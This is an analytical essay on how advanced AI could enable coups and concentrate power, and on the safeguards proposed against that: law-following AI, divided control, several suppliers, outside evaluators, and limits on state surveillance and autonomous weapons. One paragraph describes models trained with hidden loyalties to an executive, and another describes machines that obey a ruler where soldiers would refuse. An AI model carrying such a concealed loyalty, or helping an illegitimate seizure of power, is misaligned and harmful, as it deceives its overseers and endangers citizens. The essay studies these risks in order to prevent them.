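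In August 1991, a KGB commando unit similarly refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the men trying to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and their coup collapsed within three days.

Refusing orders only works if enough people do it. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders imprisoned him, and other officers cleared the streets, killing at least several hundred people.

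A ruler with an army of obedient machines would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. In the bargaining illustration, an elite never concedes more than it would lose by crushing a revolt, and soldiers who might disobey keep that loss high. Such soldiers also protect the vote, because they may refuse to keep a defeated president in office. If he can order machines to do it instead, q, the chance that voters remove a government that ignores them, falls towards zero.

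### Three risk factors and their safeguards

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger in detail. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, which they think could plausibly exist within five to ten years. Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, so their argument relies on reasoning and scenarios. They identify three risk factors and recommend safeguards against each.

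| Risk factor | What it means | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty to a leader | AI systems in the army or civil service openly obey one person, even against the law | Systems bound to law, with control divided among several officials |
| Hidden loyalties | AI systems seem to serve an institution but secretly serve someone else | Independent audits and several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | A few people have much more capable AI than everyone else | Access for several branches of government, outside auditors and, where safe, the public |

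Military AI could end up loyal to a leader even if nobody plots to make it so. A president is usually the lawful head of the armed forces, so engineers have a good reason to build systems that follow presidential orders. This becomes dangerous when an order is illegal and the designers never settled whether the order or the law takes priority. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on America's annual defence bill, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording allows systems to put the law first but doesn't require them to.

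Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. Forethought would also divide control of military AI, so that no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Several senior officials might have to approve important orders, and a judge might be able to veto them.

Companies have started to write rules of this kind for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them for mass surveillance. But OpenAI can change the document at any time, so Forethought also wants such rules in laws and government contracts.

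Requiring AI to obey the law works much better against a sudden coup than against a leader who changes the law first. Hungary's governing party won enough seats in 2010 to replace the constitution, and legally did so the next year. Law-abiding AI would have helped the party do this. Human officials sometimes resign or delay when given orders that are legal but wrong, but nobody knows how to write a rule that makes AI do the same without also letting it overrule elected governments. Forethought proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests. The principle is sound but hard to apply, because most of what governments do helps one party or another.

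An executive might have a model trained with a hidden loyalty to him, and its users would notice nothing until he gave it an order. Researchers have trained models to hide an aim, though so far only in basic forms that are easy to discover. Forethought expects more advanced versions to be much harder to find, especially if the developer's AI is better than the auditors'. If an army buys from several unconnected developers rather than one, a single compromised supplier does not control all of the army's AI, and the army can use each developer's AI to check the others' work.

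Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous because rivals can't counter a capability they lack or don't know about. Legislatures are poorly placed to learn about such capabilities. The US Congress closed its own technology research office in 1995, so it depends heavily on what agencies and companies tell it. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that. A threshold based on user numbers is poorly suited to preventing a coup, because a very capable system with five users is more worrying than a mediocre one with 50,000.

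Someone determined to seize power could try to remove these safeguards beforehand. Forethought replies that a leader can't remove all of them alone, and that many people would only attempt a coup if they had an easy opportunity. The second point is persuasive, because even safeguards that only add delay and witnesses would stop such people. Forethought also hopes that leaders will support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is less persuasive, because a president or the head of a leading AI company already has a fair idea of who that will be.

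### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The evidence that AI can help a government control its citizens is stronger than the evidence that it can replace soldiers. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition. Local authorities bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

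The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because some kinds of weather make protests more likely. Comparing places that had more of the technology with places that had less would have been misleading, since unrest was one of the reasons for buying it. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favoured protests led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

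The police purchases also helped the AI industry. Companies that won a government contract for facial recognition produced about 49% more software in the following two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a companion paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were particularly likely to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

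The weather comparison is clever, but the economists acknowledge that they can't measure the technology's effect on unrest directly. News reports also miss protests that censors hide. If the authorities with the most cameras were also the best at censorship, the technology would look more effective than it was.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu's study of an earlier generation of surveillance, points to the same conclusion. It compares Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. Xu argues that a government that can identify its real opponents doesn't need to keep everyone else content. In the bargaining illustration, that means a lower p, the chance that people manage to act together.

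Surveillance has not put an end to mass protest in China. In November 2022 crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid-19 restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. The protests were probably only one reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. Police later traced some of the protesters through their phones. This surveillance still relied on human police and officials, so China's experience shows little about whether a ruler could do without them.

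### Amodei's four limits on the state

In June 2026 Amodei proposed four limits on what the American government may do with AI. None of them had become law by early December.

One proposal would make fully autonomous weapons, and any system that directs them, answer to courts, legislation and senior human officers. A legal panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. A Pentagon directive currently requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under this directive, an officer can assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates by itself, without a person approving each shot. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the directive's reviews when there is an urgent military need.

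Congress has moved slowly from asking for information towards setting rules. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the relevant committees about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate draft for 2027 that goes much further. Human operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House's draft is looser and would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy.

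The Senate committee's rules would be a real improvement, but they would leave control with commanders and operators, who answer to the president, so they would do more to prevent accidents than an illegal order from the top. The Pentagon office that would test the weapons also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on 8 December, but the bill had not yet become law.

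Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for the police as well as the army. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already forbids most use of the army to enforce the law at home, but the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions. The ban would disrupt little, because police forces don't depend on such weapons now. But it would not stop a president who was willing to ignore it, unless the weapons were built not to operate illegally.

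His third proposal concerns personal data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Agencies can buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. This matters more with AI, which can analyse millions of people's records and infer things no human analyst would have had time to look for.

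In April 2024, the House passed a bill to close this loophole by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. According to Rep. Lofgren's office, the new Government Surveillance Reform Act would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and its allies were still asking Congress to act. The bill is linked to a dispute over Section 702, which allowed the government to intercept foreigners' communications and search them for Americans' messages without a warrant. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that this programme expired in June and that some legislators wanted to use the defence bill to revive it before a new, more sceptical Congress took office. The programme's expiry did not stop agencies from buying data.

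Finally, Amodei wants anyone facing legal or regulatory action to have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would extend the right to a lawyer, which the Supreme Court guaranteed in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) to poor defendants accused of serious crimes. But public defenders often have far too many clients. A right to AI would similarly mean little without money for computing, since a person who can ask a frontier model ten questions is not equal to a prosecutor who can run it for a month.

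Amodei heads an AI developer, so he has a financial interest in these proposals. A right to AI advice would create customers for companies like his, and all four proposals restrict the state rather than AI companies. But he also wants binding safety rules for developers, and his company had already lost government business by insisting on limits much like these.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

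In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. The government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

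Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found them "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026) and permanently blocked them. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, failed to give it a hearing first, and used their power arbitrarily (Gellis and Masnick, *supply chain risk*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on the other challenge, upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). One judge dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

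The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose which wars a country may fight. The government could have acted on that argument by buying from another supplier. Instead, it went much further and tried to cut the company off from every defence contractor, which gave other suppliers a reason to keep quiet.

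The dispute also tests Forethought's idea that contract terms are a useful check because a government can't change them alone. The Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and turn to competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, though it said the contract contained similar limits. Having several suppliers protects an army against hidden loyalties, but it also makes it easier to get around any one supplier's refusal. If Congress wrote the limits into law, they would apply no matter which company won the contract.

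The same dispute affects safety regulation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for four named risks and with protection against political favouritism. Without that protection, an administration could delay the products of a company that had annoyed it and cite safety as the reason.

### Checks on company leaders

Companies have sometimes acquired the powers of a state. Amodei mentions the East India Company, which conquered much of India and by about 1800 had an army larger than Britain's. The British Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858. A legislature would probably have less time than that to bring an equally powerful AI company under control.

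Anthropic's check on itself is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would choose a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years, and would receive notice of certain major decisions. Choosing directors gives these outsiders real power, because directors can replace the chief executive.

However, a large enough majority of shareholders can override the trust by changing its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trustees gain more seats. Anthropic's reason for the override is that an untried arrangement might need correcting. But shareholders would be most inclined to use it when the trust was keeping them from a great deal of money, which is also when the trust would matter most. Anthropic also wrote the rules, and no public authority has a duty to defend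 them.

Formal power over a chief executive may not be enough to constrain one. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them saying they might follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees' leverage outweighed the board's legal authority. Employees might on another occasion use that leverage to stop an executive, but they will lose it if AI does most of the company's research.

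Outside evaluators can at least tell others what is happening. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

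OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication. Some secrecy is necessary, because a report that explained how to steal a model or remove its safeguards would do harm. But a company could use the same power to hide embarrassing findings. A sensible compromise would be to give a government body, or a committee of Congress, the full version of every report.

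Comparing AI evaluators to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, whereas evaluators are in AI companies by invitation. There is good evidence that independence changes what inspectors report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Despite this evidence, Anthropic's draft safety bill would let companies pay their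 own evaluators.

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

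Nobody outside the company can tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. Companies need to protect secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the three researchers also said they feared their colleagues had become less willing to disagree openly about safety, which could happen even if the company's account is correct.

Such employees have little legal protection. California's SB 53 protects certain workers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, but not those who report them to private evaluators. If companies rely on evaluators to reassure the public, the law should specify what employees may tell the evaluators.

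### One national project or several

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. A single national project would put the government in charge of both frontier AI and the army that uses it. Supporters think such a project would be safer than leaving development to competing companies, mainly because it would reduce racing and make secrets easier to protect.

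Companies that fear losing customers have a reason to release models before they finish testing them. The head of a single project could wait for the tests to finish. Such a project would end the race between American companies but not the race with China, which it might make worse if Chinese leaders thought it was a weapons programme.

The security argument is stronger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that start-ups could not keep such secrets from foreign spies and that the government would have to step in. More developers also mean more targets. If four companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%. A single project could concentrate its guards and experts, but it would also be the most attractive target. Soviet spies penetrated the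 original Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design.

However, a single centralised project could give its leader, or the president, AI that nobody else could match. Hadshar and Davidson, two of the three people behind Forethought's work on coups, tentatively opposed centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found its effect on racing and security uncertain but thought it would clearly concentrate power. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, and to include safeguards against a coup if they go ahead.

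Having several projects also increases the number of people who might try to seize power. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the head of any leading project has a 2% chance of trying. With only one project, an attempt might succeed half the time, so the overall risk is 1%. With four projects, the other three could resist. If each attempt then had a 5% chance of success, the overall risk would be 0.4%. If each had a 15% chance, it would be 1.2%, slightly worse than with one project. In this example, competition reduces the overall risk only if it cuts an attempt's chance of success from 50% to about 12.5% or less.

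Many rulers have set up extra security forces to balance their armies. In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), Erica De Bruin studied this practice in 110 countries from 1969 to 2009. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where such forces existed, but creating a new one made an attempt more likely in the following year. Although AI developers are not armies, the pattern is a warning that people may act early to prevent a loss of power.

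Attempts to disperse power can also backfire. A disaster involving an open-weight model could lead to the tight central control that Drago and Laine fear. Tightening limits on only companies or only officials may just change who could take over. Armies also worry that checks will slow them down in war. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth declared that "speed wins", which suggests that a safeguard requiring several approvals might be set aside in a crisis.

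The American nuclear programme ended up somewhere between one project and several. In 1946 Congress transferred the bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission and set up a powerful committee to oversee it. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with the first at Los Alamos. This divided the work of designing weapons, but the president kept sole authority to use them. An AI project that copied this arrangement would also need to divide the power to give orders.

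Without merging AI projects, governments could get much of the same security benefit by requiring several developers to meet the same strict standards against theft and to share information about threats. They could also let developers talk to each other about delaying a dangerous model. Some racing would remain, but governments could still merge the projects later, whereas splitting up a merged project would require the consent of whoever controlled it.
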